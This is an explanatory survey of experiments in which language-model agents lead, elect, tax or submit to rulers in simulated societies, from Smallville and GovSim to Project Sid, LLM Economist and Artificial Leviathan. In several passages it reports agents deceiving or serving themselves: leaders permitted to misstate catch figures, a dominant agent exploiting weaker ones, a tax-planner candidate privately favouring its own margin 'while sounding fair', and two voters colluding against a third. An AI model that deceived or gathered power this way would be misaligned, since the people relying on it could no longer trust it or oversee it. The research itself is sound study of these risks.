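# Language-model agents as rulers and elected leaders in simulated societies

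## What does it mean for an AI agent to rule a simulated society?

Since 2023, researchers have built small artificial societies whose inhabitants run on language models, the text-producing AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The inhabitants share a town, a lake or a stock of food in a simulation like a computer game. They talk, trade and act on what they remember, often for about a dozen rounds and in a few cases for weeks. In some of these societies, one inhabitant has a power that the others lack, such as proposing the group's policy, making law without a vote, or taking its share of the food after everyone else.

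Researchers have different reasons for running such experiments. In *Generative Agents*, an early paper in this line of work, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) hoped that artificial populations could help test social science theories. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) raises the AI safety concern that when many AI agents work together, a dominant one might exploit the weaker ones, manipulate what they know and gather power. The meaning of "ruling" in each experiment depends on how the researchers built the agent and what the simulation's rules let it do to the others.

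### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in a text and continues it. It retains nothing from earlier requests unless their text is included in the new one. A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to the model, reads a choice from the reply, carries it out in the game, stores the result and repeats the process. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, divides an agent into a brain (the model with its memory and planning), perception and action. In most simulated societies, the agent perceives by reading text and acts by choosing from a menu.

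The prompt is the text that the program sends to the model. For *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) built AgentElect, a simulated fishery in which agents vote for leaders. Before a decision, their program writes a prompt that contains a description of the task, the agent's role, the current leader's identity and agenda, the latest catch figures, the agent's most salient memories, and an instruction that either asks for honesty in public statements or permits deception. The model then answers with, for example, a number of tons to catch.

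Some prompts also contain a persona, a description of the character the agent should play. In AgentElect, leadership candidates get a persona based on social value orientation, a scale from competitive to altruistic that reflects how an agent weighs its own gain against the group's. Ordinary fishers get a neutral persona. If a leader with a competitive persona depletes the lake's fish, the persona is part of the explanation.

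Memory matters once a game's history no longer fits in a single prompt. Park and colleagues gave each of the 25 agents in their town, Smallville, a running record in plain sentences. For every decision, the program scored the entries by how recently the agent had used them, how important the model had rated them on a scale of one to ten, and how relevant they were to the situation, then gave the model only the highest-scoring ones. Two or three times a day, it also asked the model to draw general conclusions from recent entries and stored these as new memories. In an ablation study, the researchers removed parts of this system, and a hundred human judges found the agents' answers to interview questions less believable with each removal. The study measured believability rather than good government, but a leader agent's conduct also comes from the model and the surrounding program together,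 so credit or blame can't go to the model alone.

An agent that rules a simulated society can take only the actions the program permits. If it writes that it is cancelling the election, nothing happens unless the program offers a way to cancel elections. Park and colleagues also caution that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

### The candidate of Smallville

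The best-known early case of an agent seeking office comes from Smallville. The researchers wrote into the starting memories of one agent, Sam Moore, that he was running for mayor, then let the town run for two game days without intervening. At the start only Sam knew of his candidacy. By the end eight of the 25 agents knew, and the researchers checked the memory records to confirm that all eight had heard of it in conversation. One neighbour thought Sam was out of touch with the community, while another planned to vote for him. Users could also address an agent as its "inner voice". When a user did this to tell another agent, John, to run against Sam, John ran and told his family.

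Park and colleagues report no vote and no mayor in office, so the case is a precedent for agents gossiping about a campaign, but hardly for agents ruling. Their finding that the agents were overly cooperative is more relevant to later work, because subjects who seldom refuse anything are a weak check on a leader. Isabella, who was planning a party, rarely turned down a suggestion even when it didn't fit her character. The researchers suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests politely.

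### The shared lake

Many of the later experiments with leader agents use a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone in the group can draw on and that collapses if they take too much. Fisheries, forests and irrigation systems are the usual examples. Each user gains by taking a little more, but everyone loses if all do so. In 1968, Garrett Hardin popularized the pessimistic view that users will ruin such a resource, which he called the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom later showed that real communities often prevent this with their own rules and monitoring.

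*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts language-model agents into this dilemma with a simulation called GovSim, which later became the basis for AgentElect and several other leadership experiments. In its basic scenario, five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. If each takes 10 tons in a month, 50 tons remain, the stock doubles, and the lake is full again. At that rate, each fisher catches 120 tons in twelve months.

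Suppose one fisher takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each. They catch 60 tons in total, and the remaining 40 grow back only to 80. After the same catches in the second month, the remaining 20 tons grow to 40. In the third month the five want 60 tons but catch the last 40. The group has landed 160 tons instead of 600, and the greedy fisher has at most 60, half of what it would have caught by taking 10 a month.

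Each month in GovSim, all agents privately submit their catch at the same time, the simulation carries out the catches and discloses who took what, the agents talk freely, and then the fish reproduce. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery permanently collapses. Survival time is the number of months the stock lasts, and survival rate is the share of runs in which it lasts all twelve. Piatti and colleagues also measured how evenly the agents shared the total catch and how often a catch exceeded the sustainable limit.

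GovSim has no leader, and every agent reads the same instructions, which the designers worded to encourage neither greed nor cooperation. The researchers tested fifteen models on the lake and on two equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, with five runs of each. GPT-4o did best and sustained the resource in 53.3% of its runs, while many smaller models used it up within the first month. Agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not talk to each other. Reminding them what would happen if everyone exceeded the sustainable amount added four months to the average survival time.

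A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results, but newer groups of agents do better without a leader than the earlier ones did. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran eight recent models on a similar lake, with the added rule that agents who catch too little eventually drop out. With nobody governing, 72.5% of the runs reached the final round with at least one fisher active. Five of the six models in Borah's main comparison kept a pool alive in every run when all agents had equal power.

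One test in the original study hints at why a leader might matter. Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer with no special power to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had had three months to settle into cooperation, and the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

### Coming to lead, and what a leader may do

An agent can become a leader in several ways, and the method affects what an experiment can show. The simplest is for the experimenter to appoint one. Borah makes one of four agents a "boss" or a "king", and AgentElect includes runs with a single fixed leader. This gives the cleanest comparison, because the researcher decides exactly what the leader has that the others lack. It also removes any question of consent.

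With elections, an agent rules by the consent of other agents. In AgentElect's elected runs, four candidates with different personas each write an agenda at the start of every cycle, the remaining agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Harvest, discussion and private reflection follow before the next campaign.

A third route to power is submission by the other agents, which requires no office set up by the researchers beforehand. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people would accept a sovereign to escape a war of all against all. Its agents farm, trade or fight over food and land each day to survive, and the researchers examine whether the others come to accept one agent's authority.

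Finally, an assembly can hold power jointly. Rehm's five agents may propose laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the world, and a majority vote puts it into force for the rest of the run. In Rehm's "dictator" variant, one agent can enact valid laws without the others' approval. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the vote, since the agents can write the same kinds of law in both.

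An agent's title is a poor guide to its power. AgentElect's leader sets an agenda, opens the discussion and writes a report on the harvest. Rehm points out that no vote there authorises a binding action, because each agent still chooses its own catch. The leader therefore resembles the chair of a meeting more than a governor. It does control information, because only the leader sees the true catch figures when it writes its report. It may misstate them, at the risk that rivals call it out later. Borah's king has much stronger power, because it moves last and may take everything the others have left in the pool.

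Borah defines hierarchy by the order of moves and by how much each agent may take, and gives the agents no names, ages or personalities. This is a sensible precaution, because models are trained on many stories about kings. The role labels "boss" and "king" remain, however.

Taxing and punishing need separate treatment because one can exist without the other. In *Project Sid* (2024), a simulation with 25 taxed voters, a fixed rule set the tax at 20%, and agents received a signal to put goods into community chests. The designers left out guards and police, so no agent had the job of enforcing the tax. Rehm's laws, by contrast, can cap catches, fine those who exceed the cap, move resources between accounts and expel a member. The simulation executes these laws automatically, so whoever controls lawmaking also controls punishment.

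The last power is staying in office, and designers often set the rules for this in advance. AgentElect's winner faces a new vote every cycle. The peasants cannot remove Borah's king, which reigns until the game ends or the pool collapses.

### Headlines about models that run towns

Press reports on one widely noticed experiment have been confused about who rules. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), published in *Fortune*, describes five simulations "each governed by a different AI". In the OECD's AI incident monitor, the entry *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) has a summary, marked as AI-generated, that likewise describes the models as tasked with governing virtual societies.

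Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, describes five worlds, each with ten inhabitants who had different jobs and whose proposals needed 70% approval. The worlds differed in which models played the inhabitants. Four worlds each used a single model for all ten, and the fifth mixed several. No model governed a town from above, so "Claude ran a town" means that ten copies of Claude lived in one and voted on its rules. The result may be evidence about how a population of near-identical agents behaves, but it is not evidence about how Claude would treat subjects.

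Simulations in this field commonly run every agent on the same model, which complicates experiments that have a ruler. GovSim's five fishers each use their own instance of a single model, as the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains. Borah also runs the king and the peasants on the same model within each game. When Borah replaces GPT-4o with another model, both the king and the peasants change, so either could cause a worse outcome. Isolating the ruler's effect would require changing the king's model while keeping the peasants' model fixed.

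### Serving the group, favouring allies, keeping power

Three kinds of conduct are of most interest in a leader agent, and each requires its own comparison.

Service to the population is the easiest to measure, by whether the stock lasts longer under the leader, whether the members get more in total, and whether they share it evenly. The comparison has to be with a leaderless group in the same game, because an improvement over another study's baseline would mean very little. Without a leader, GPT-4o kept the resource from collapsing in 53.3% of the runs in GovSim, in every run of Borah's four-agent pool, and in none of AgentElect's, where eight agents face a stock that regrows at a random rate.

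Even the right baseline doesn't show whether a gain comes from having any agenda to follow, from the leader's persona, or from the group's freedom to choose. AgentElect isolates the effect of choice by comparing an elected leader with a fixed one. Averages can also make a leader look good even when it takes a large share of the gain, so Borah reports the leader extraction rate, the share of the stock left by the others that the leader then takes for itself.

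Favouritism means giving allies more than an impartial rule would. Suppose a leader divides 60 tons of fish among five agents, giving 18 to each of two supporters and 8 to each of the other three. Each supporter gets 6 tons more than in an equal split, but this may be because the supporters worked harder or were closer to starvation. A convincing test repeats the division with the alliances swapped and everything else unchanged, or puts a leader without allies in the same position. If agents get the extra fish only when they are the leader's allies, the leader is playing favourites.

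Entrenchment is harder to identify. It is a leader's use of its power to keep or extend that power against the group's ability to remove it. Long tenure alone doesn't qualify, since a group may keep re-electing a leader because the lake is well stocked. Better evidence would be a leader that stays in office because it expelled a challenger, changed the rules for its own removal, or misreported the stock before a vote. The useful comparison is with a leader in the same position that lacks that power, or with one that has it but was given different instructions. Entrenchment also requires that the group be able to remove the leader. Borah's king cannot lose its seat, so the absence of any attempt to keep it is not evidence of restraint.

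For all three, testing humans in the same role would show whether the behavior is specific to language models or tends to appear in anyone who holds the position. Borah's games at least have a human precedent, the "bosses and kings" experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker published in 2011. Borah kept its roles and adapted its payoffs, but changed the setting to a pool that regrows over up to twelve rounds, so the human results are only a loose reference.

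## How have simulated societies taxed their members?

Taxes let researchers compare what agents owe with what they pay, and see whether payments change when the law does. In the tax experiment of *Project Sid*, language-model agents carry their taxes to a chest themselves and vote on changes to the rate, but no agent is the ruler. In a later simulation from Princeton, one agent sets the rates for everyone and the software collects the money.

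### Taxpayers in Minecraft

Altera, the California startup behind *Project Sid*, aims to build what it calls digital humans. It set its simulations in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials, make tools and build. In *'Digital humans' in a virtual world* (2025), Altera's chief executive, Robert Yang, told the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell that a software library translates the game's internal codes into English, so that a language model can read that an agent is holding a pickaxe.

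Altera's agents act in real time and may talk, walk and plan at once. Their words and actions can therefore conflict, which rarely happens in turn-based simulations. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, one process may have her answer "Sure thing!" while another sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a tool he never received. To prevent this, Altera built PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), an architecture of ten modules that run at the same time. They include memory, speech, goal-setting, a social module that interprets what other agents feel and intend, and a module that checks whether an action had the expected result. Many consist of a language model with its own prompt. A central module, the cognitive controller, receives a filtered selection of what the others have recorded, makes the high-level decisions and broadcasts them, so that speech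 and movement follow the same plan.

The tax experiment puts 29 such agents in one world. Twenty-five are constituents, who have occupations, pay taxes and vote. Three are influencers, who campaign for or against taxation. The last is an election manager, which runs the voting from a remote location. A run lasts 20 minutes. Every two minutes a tax season opens for 20 seconds, during which agents should put 20% of their inventory into a community chest, as a written constitution requires. In Altera's published example, a builder starts with 60 items of wood and stone, so its first payment would be 12 items. An agent that gathered nothing between seasons and paid in full five times would have about a third of its goods left.

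The constitution can change once, halfway through the run. At five minutes, constituents and influencers comment on it. At six minutes, the election manager turns the comments into a list of amendments, and at seven the constituents vote yes, no or abstain on each one. The votes are counted by eight minutes, but the agents receive the new constitution only at ten, after the fifth tax season. It then applies for five more seasons.

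Before the constitution changed, constituents paid about 20% on average, whether influencers were for or against taxes. The comments and votes showed that ten minutes of campaigning had changed opinions, but payments stayed at the legal rate until the law changed. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the amended constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, constituents voted for higher taxes and then paid more.

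Altera ran two controls. In the first, the researchers froze the constitution, so agents commented as before but the law stayed the same. Payments also stayed the same, which rules out the campaign alone, or the passage of time, as the cause of the shift. In the second, the constitution could change, but the agents ran on a reduced architecture with only memory, the cognitive controller and the module that carries out actions. Payments rose after the vote whether the influencers campaigned for or against taxes. The researchers conclude that the missing modules are necessary for influence to spread among constituents. That seems reasonable, but they removed the modules together, so it isn't clear which one matters, and they don't explain why payments rose in a society exposed only to anti-tax campaigners.

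Each combination of influencers and conditions had four runs, 24 in all. All 25 constituents in a run hear the same three influencers and live under the same amended constitution, so each run yields only one new law, and the evidence is weaker than the number of taxpayers suggests. No run left out the influencers or included both pro-tax and anti-tax ones. The difference between the pro-tax and anti-tax runs is informative, but the experiment doesn't show how these constituents would have voted without influencers.

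Their honesty is harder to interpret. No agent punished evasion, yet on average the constituents paid what they owed. They may have accepted the law as binding, in some loose sense. A more mundane explanation is that a language model with "20%" in its instructions tends to deposit 20%, much as Isabella in Smallville went along with most of what her neighbours suggested. Payments also followed the written rate in the frozen-constitution control, which fits both explanations. A better test would give some agents a reason to cheat, such as a shortage of materials or a persona that resents the tax. The traits of Altera's example builder concern construction and trade and don't mention taxes.

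### Who ruled?

Altera left out police because agents that enforce the law would have been complicated to build. In several runs, though, a constituent who worked as a guard chose to stand by the chests between tax seasons.

The election manager had more formal power than any other agent. Its prompt describes it as "essentially a legislator" and tells it to write a few amendments, about as long as the existing laws, that reflect all the opinions in the comments. After the vote, one language-model call returns the text of the amendments that passed and another rewrites the constitution to match. Constituents could vote only on what the manager had drafted, unlike Rehm's fishers, who can propose laws of their own. The manager could have dropped a popular proposal or weakened a successful one in the rewriting, and the voters had no way to appeal. Altera's researchers do not report that this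 happened, but they also did not test for it, for example by giving the same comments to a manager with a different prompt.

The influencers held no office, but the tax law changed in the direction they argued for, and Altera had set that direction in their prompts. Altera wrote in the prompt for Thorin, an anti-tax warrior and community leader, that 20% is far too high and that the rate should be around 5 to 10%. It prompted Lira, a pro-tax miner, to call for at least 25%. Constituents in the anti-tax run adopted a rate of 5 to 10%, the same range as in Thorin's prompt.

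That number could have reached the constitution in two ways. Thorin and his allies talked to constituents, who may have repeated the figure in their own comments. The influencers also sent comments directly to the election manager, which drafted amendments from all the comments. The result therefore doesn't separate persuasion from direct submission, although constituents still had to vote for the amendment. To measure persuasion alone, Altera would have needed a condition in which influencers could talk to constituents but not submit comments.

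Nobody appears to have spent the taxes. Altera's technical report describes goods going into the chests, but no budget, public works or treasurer, and no agent taking anything out. According to TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft*, the agents could vote on policies for both raising and spending money, but the technical report covers only the raising. Altera studied distribution in a separate experiment, where a chef chose whom to feed, but the chef's food did not come from taxes.

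Because the tax revenue was never spent, the experiment can't show whether a government served its members. Constituents gave up a fifth of their goods every two minutes and received nothing that the researchers measured, so a cut to 9% left them better off in the only way they recorded. No agent controlled the public chest, so none could embezzle from it or use it to reward friends. The experiment does offer evidence about law, because agents followed a written rule without enforcement and followed the new version after a vote.

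The designers, rather than the agents, supplied the constitution, the ballot and the timetable. Altera's researchers write that their agents "cannot simulate *de novo* emergence" of innovations such as democratic systems or money, because the underlying models were trained on existing human knowledge. They add that the agents lack strong inner drives, such as survival, curiosity and community, that might push a society to develop.

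### The Trump and Harris worlds

Altera's publicity made bolder claims. Çıtak (2024), *Altera's Project Sid builds an entire civilization on Minecraft with AI agents*, reproduces Yang's announcement of 3 September 2024. The announcement preceded the technical report and promised more than 1,000 autonomous agents with an "emergent" economy, culture, religion and government. If "emergent" government refers to anything like the tax experiment, the word is too strong.

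The demonstrations also included two worlds with rival political leaders, described most fully in CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft*. One leader was modelled on Donald Trump and the other on Kamala Harris, then the opposing candidates for the American presidency. In each world, the agents could vote to amend a shared constitution kept in Google Docs. Yang reported that agents in the Trump world passed laws to increase the number of police, while those in the Harris world focused on criminal justice reform and removing the death penalty. He said that agents "can form a democracy and govern themselves".

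The candidate worlds look similar to the tax experiment, which also involved a constitution, amendments and a vote. But the tax experiment had no candidates or leaders, and its outcome was a share of inventory that the researchers measured before and after a change in the law. Altera published no count of runs and no control for the candidate worlds, and its technical report does not include them. Its description also leaves unclear whether the leaders could draft laws, veto them or do neither.

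The names are also a problem, because a language model is trained on a lot of text about Trump and Harris and can associate one with policing and the other with justice reform before the simulation starts. That association alone could explain Yang's result. Swapping the names while keeping the two leaders' stated policies would have tested this, and so would giving the policies to invented characters, as Altera did with Thorin and Lira. CryptoSlate also wondered whether the company had tuned the demonstration for particular results, after a Reddit user who had tried the agents complained that they did not follow commands well.

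Altera also tried a more traditional ruler. *What is Project Sid?*, the post that launched the project, describes a queen who delegates a task, such as making an iron pickaxe, to managers, who pass it on to workers. If one agent in the chain communicated badly, the others drifted further and further from the original goal. The post contains no figures, but any ruler who acts through subordinates could plausibly have this problem. A bad outcome under such a queen may therefore come from miscommunication rather than a bad order.

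Yang has said that the harder question is how to measure a society. He told Mitchell that there was no measure for whether a group of agents had a functioning economy, or for how widely an idea ought to spread. The Princeton researchers chose a formula to measure their own simulated society.

### A planner that sets the rates

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), one language-model agent, the planner, designs an income tax for up to 100 workers, who are also language-model agents. The workers' only decision is how many hours to work, from 0 to 100 a week. Each worker's income is its hours multiplied by its fixed skill level, which acts as a wage. The researchers drew the skill levels from a distribution fitted to 2023 data from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau household survey.

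Each worker also has a persona with views on taxes. One is a 32-year-old startup founder who feels that higher taxes punish success. Another is a 45-year-old teacher who sees taxes as a civic duty and thinks the wealthy should pay more.

The software deducts the tax and divides the proceeds equally among all the workers. If two workers earn $40,000 and $160,000 and the planner sets a flat tax of 25%, they pay $10,000 and $40,000, get $25,000 each back, and end up with $55,000 and $145,000. So even a flat tax moves money to the poorer worker. Unlike Altera's constituents, these workers can't withhold the tax and can only respond by working more or less. The planner has no treasury to spend, hoard or steal from, because all the money goes back to the workers.

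Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and the followers respond to it. The leader does best if it anticipates their response. For instance, a planner that raises the top tax rate has to account for high earners working fewer hours, which would reduce revenue.

Karten and colleagues' planner learns about these responses by trial and error. At the start of each tax year, it may raise or lower the rate in each income bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The workers then adjust their hours over 128 steps, and the software scores the society's welfare. The planner's next prompt contains recent scores, summaries of incomes and worker satisfaction, and the best schedule so far. The underlying model stays the same but receives a longer record of what worked, a method called in-context reinforcement learning.

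The planner's performance depended considerably on its prompt and the length of the tax year. With the full prompt, it reached 84.9% of the best attainable welfare. This fell to 77.9% when the researchers removed the sentence encouraging it to try new tax schedules, and to 63.0% when they removed the sentence telling it to settle on a successful one. With tax years of only eight steps, the planner reached 62.3%, because the workers had not finished adjusting when the rates changed again. With 128 steps it reached 90.0%, and longer years brought no further gain.

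### What the planner maximizes

In this simulation, welfare starts from each worker's utility, a measure of how well off the worker is. Utility rises with income after tax and rebate, but by less and less as the worker gets richer, and it falls with hours worked. In one version, it also drops by a fixed penalty if the language model, playing the worker's persona, judges that the worker is dissatisfied with the tax system. The founder, for example, is satisfied if it keeps at least 65 cents of its next dollar and pays less than a quarter of its income overall. Karten and colleagues chose the penalty so that a tax rate one bracket out of line with the persona's wishes would cut utility in half.

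The software calculates a score for the whole society by dividing each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income and adding up the results. This gives poorer workers more weight, so one unit of utility for a worker who earns $40,000 counts as much as four units for a worker who earns $160,000. The researchers built this preference into the score and measured how well the planner maximized it, without asking the planner whether it cared about equality.

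Because the formula gives more weight to workers that currently earn less, a worker gains weight by cutting its hours, so the welfare score can in principle rise while the society produces less. Karten and colleagues report that the distribution of pre-tax incomes stayed stable, which suggests that this did not drive their results. Still, a 10% rise in the welfare score does not mean that anyone is 10% richer.

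The researchers compared the planner's taxes with two benchmarks. One was the actual schedule of US federal income tax rates for 2024. The other came from the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula gives the best tax rate on the next dollar at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on extra money for people above that income, relative to everyone else. The factor a reflects how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The elasticity, e, is how strongly people's reported income shrinks when the tax on it goes up. If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is about 62%. If people respond twice as strongly, so that e is 0.5, the best rate falls to about 44%.

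Karten and colleagues argue that the elasticity is the weak point in calculating the Saez schedule, because it changes when the tax does, and a change in one bracket can affect behaviour in another. They therefore started from the planner's own solution instead of calculating the Saez schedule from scratch, tried small changes to that solution and kept the version with the highest welfare.

With the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher than the US rates, and the Saez schedule scored 114% higher. The planner flattened the lower brackets and cut the top rate by five points. In a simpler version with three brackets and no satisfaction penalty, the Saez schedule again scored highest, and the planner set lower rates throughout. Karten and colleagues report that the planner came within 10 to 35% of the Saez optimum.

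They write in their abstract that the planner's solutions improve welfare relative to Saez, but their own comparison contradicts this. Saez is also not an independent baseline, since its schedule began as the planner's. A fair description is that the planner found a good region and a local search then found a better schedule nearby. The advantage over the US rates also needs careful interpretation, because Congress did not design those rates to maximize this formula in a country where the government returns all its revenue in equal cheques.

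The choice of model also affected welfare. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and reached 90.0% of the maximum welfare. In a separate comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 97.8% and GPT-4o 98.2%. The researchers swapped the model for the whole simulation, workers included, so some of the gain may come from workers choosing their hours better.

I take these results as evidence of competence at a task, with little bearing on how a model would govern of its own accord. The planner was told what to maximize, had no income of its own, and could not benefit from a bad tax schedule, so it served the group about as well as its search allowed.

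### When workers elect the planner

Karten and colleagues loosen some of these restrictions in a voting variant. At the end of each tax year, the workers vote on whether to keep the current planner or replace it with a challenger, and the candidates write platforms to win votes. The new planner inherits the record of past tax schedules.

A candidate now has an interest in the outcome. In the researchers' example, the candidate plans to lower the rates on middle incomes and give founders a tax credit, paid for by a tax increase on incomes above $1 million. In its private reasoning, the candidate notes that this protects its own margin for reinvestment "while sounding fair to the median voter". The appointed planner's only goal was the welfare of society, so the two versions of the simulation differ both in the ruler's goal and in how the ruler is chosen.

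Karten and colleagues describe two runs with elections. In the first, which had three workers, two of them repeatedly voted each other into the planner's seat. Their utility stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower, at roughly 6,000. The researchers call this a textbook tyranny of the majority and stress that no hand-written rule produced it. But some of it came from the set-up, since any two of three voters can outvote the third under majority rule, and the personas come with conflicting views on tax. The run is good evidence that language-model agents can find such a coalition, but a single run isn't enough to tell how often they do.

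In the second run, with 100 workers, the planner lost its seat almost every year. Each new planner reset the taxes, and welfare jumped under good schedules and drifted under poor ones. The researchers argue that this turnover can outperform a fixed optimal tax when people want different things. That may be right, since frequent replacement forces a society to try many schedules, but it would also remove good planners as readily as bad ones. A single run with fluctuating welfare is weak evidence for the claim.

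### Scripted tax collectors

In *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026) simulated the members of their societies with an algorithm called CAB instead of language models. They tuned CAB to approximate how people play this kind of game. They decided against language models because they thought these were still poor at numerical tasks such as optimizing economic outcomes. That is a reasonable worry about the Princeton workers too, since their only task is of this kind.

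The governments in this study follow scripts that set how they tax, whether they punish theft and non-payment, and how they share out what they collect. Each round, the 20 members of a society receive tokens, which they can keep, give to someone or use to attack and steal. Richards and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find the best script for each of several goals, then ran every combination of goal and starting conditions 100 times. Because the ruler follows its script exactly, any difference in outcome comes from the rules and the starting conditions rather than from a model's character.

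Which governments served members best depended on the starting conditions. When everyone began with equal wealth, the best governments were almost powerless, holding at most 3% of society's wealth, and strong ones reduced growth. With four organized thieves among the 20 members, the best governments held between 27 and 31%. When wealth began as unequal as in Great Britain, a government that balanced prosperity and equality held about a quarter. It raised total wealth by 38% over a society with no government and cut the Gini index, an inequality measure where 0 is perfect equality, from 0.59 to about 0.20. A government scripted to enrich itself held nearly half of all wealth under every condition.

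Richards and colleagues also let members choose between two tax collectors. One distributed its revenue to reduce inequality, and the other paid members back in proportion to their fees. Across 1,000 simulations, the first attracted slightly more members, 39% against 35%, including 70% of the poorest class. But richer members mostly avoided it, so it ended up with 3.8% of society's wealth, against 13.9% for the second. In the Princeton elections, by contrast, every worker had one vote, and a majority could elect the planner regardless of income.

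In the most extreme comparison, one of the two institutions attacked and robbed anyone who did not belong to it. It won 87% of the members, and the society prospered because almost no one was left to rob. This worked only when no strong rival was already in place to defend its own members. The 87% does not measure approval, because members in this model join whichever institution makes them richest, and this one attacked those who stayed outside.

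## Do agents in a state of nature submit to a sovereign?

The Princeton planner, whether appointed or elected, filled an office that researchers had created. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes asked why people would accept a ruler at all. He imagined them in a state of nature, without a government. Each person wants to survive and to secure food and safety for the future, nobody can rely on anyone's promise, and even a peaceful person has reason to strike first. This leads to a "war of all against all". Agreements alone can't end it, because "Covenants, without the Sword, are but words". Hobbes concluded that people would do best to hand most of their rights to a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who breaks the peace, as long as the others do the same. This agreement is the social contract, and the society under the sovereign is a commonwealth.

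Long (2019), in *Escaping the State of Nature*, compares this predicament to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a deer only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In Long's numbers, each gets 4 points if both hunt the deer and 1 point if both hunt hares. If they split, the deer hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. A hunter who thinks the other will cooperate with probability p expects 4p points from the deer and 3p + (1 − p) from a hare, so the deer is the better choice only if p is above one half. If a sovereign takes 2 points from anyone who hunts hares, a hare is worth 1 point when the other hunter cooperates and −1 otherwise, compared with 4 and 0 for the deer. Cooperating is then better whatever the other hunter does, as long as the hunters expect the sovereign to punish.

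Long's undergraduate thesis at Harvard also tested the idea on computer agents without language. They used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings. Such agents often fail to cooperate when cheating brings a higher short-term reward. Long added three features to the game and the algorithm: each agent takes account of how its opponents learn, the agents vote by majority, and the vote can establish a Sovereign that changes the rewards. With these features, the agents were significantly better at finding the cooperative strategy. Because Long programmed the vote and the Sovereign, the thesis shows that Hobbes's remedy can work on learning programs, but not that they would devise it themselves.

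Dai and colleagues reported in 2024 that language-model agents began in a state of war and then authorized an absolute sovereign without being instructed to found a state.

### Nine agents and a robber at the door

The simulation has nine agents, all running on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each starts with 2 units of food and 10 units of land, and eats 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, it may farm, offer a trade, rob another agent or donate. Its memory holds the last 30 events.

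The simulated world doesn't seem especially harsh, but the agents' prompts are much harsher. In an example memory that Dai and colleagues published, an agent farms for a day and gains 2.8 units of food, nearly enough for three days. Yet the researchers tell every agent that it is self-centered and suspicious of agents it doesn't know, that it would rather die than suffer slander, and that ethics do not restrain it. They add that farming brings food but no social position, whereas a successful robbery often brings both. They tell any agent with less than 1 unit of food that its next action will be to rob.

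The target of a robbery must answer "concede" or "resist". If it resists, the two fight, and a robber that loses gains nothing and drops in social position. If it concedes, it becomes the robber's subordinate. The robber may then take the subordinate's food and land at will, and in exchange should protect it from other robbers.

The program decides a fight by chance, weighted by the difference in the two agents' strength. A strength gap of 0.4 gives the stronger agent only about a 60% chance of winning. This matches the result from a logistic curve, a common way to turn a gap into a probability, where 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) is 0.599.

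Suppose an agent concedes after losing its first three fights against the same opponent. With a gap of 0.4, the weaker agent loses all three with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, and the stronger one with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. So when one of the two concedes after three straight defeats, it is the stronger one more than a fifth of the time. Luck in the early fights can decide who rules whom, and later fights can't correct the result, because the loser may never again challenge its superior.

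Dai and colleagues' robbery prompt describes a calculation that weighs the desire for glory and the chance of winning against the desire for peace. They tell the agent that it wouldn't want to concede if it has never lost to this robber, and that conceding becomes the correct choice only after many losses. The agents therefore don't have to discover that repeated defeat is a reason to give in.

### Twenty-one days to a commonwealth

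Dai and colleagues ran the unmodified simulation four times, and each run ended with eight agents subordinate to the ninth. They judged the society by three benchmarks drawn from Hobbes: it should begin with conflict and distrust, its members should form contracts that lead to a commonwealth, and they should then treat each other considerably more peacefully.

In the run described in most detail, robbery made up more than 60% of actions at the start, and trade and farming about 30%. Robbery declined as agents conceded to one another, and the last independent agent conceded on day 21. After that, trade and farming rose steadily and robbery kept falling, so the run met all three benchmarks.

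The researchers say that getting the same outcome in four runs helps to rule out chance. Four runs is a small sample, since a commonwealth that formed only half the time would still form in all four about one time in sixteen. But chance is a minor concern, because the simulation's rules allow no other lasting outcome.

### Why the number of rulers can only fall

The simulation starts with nine agents that have no superior. Each time one of them concedes to another, that number falls by one, and nothing in the rules increases it. Dai and colleagues made concession permanent, so a subordinate can't leave. If a superior concedes to a stronger robber, its subordinates become that robber's subordinates too.

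Suppose agent 3 has four subordinates, agent 7 has two, and one other agent is still independent. If agent 3 concedes to agent 7, agent 7 gains agent 3 and its four subordinates, for a total of seven, and only two heads remain. One more concession leaves a single sovereign. Going from nine heads to one takes exactly eight concessions by heads, so the run that finished on day 21 averaged one about every two and a half days.

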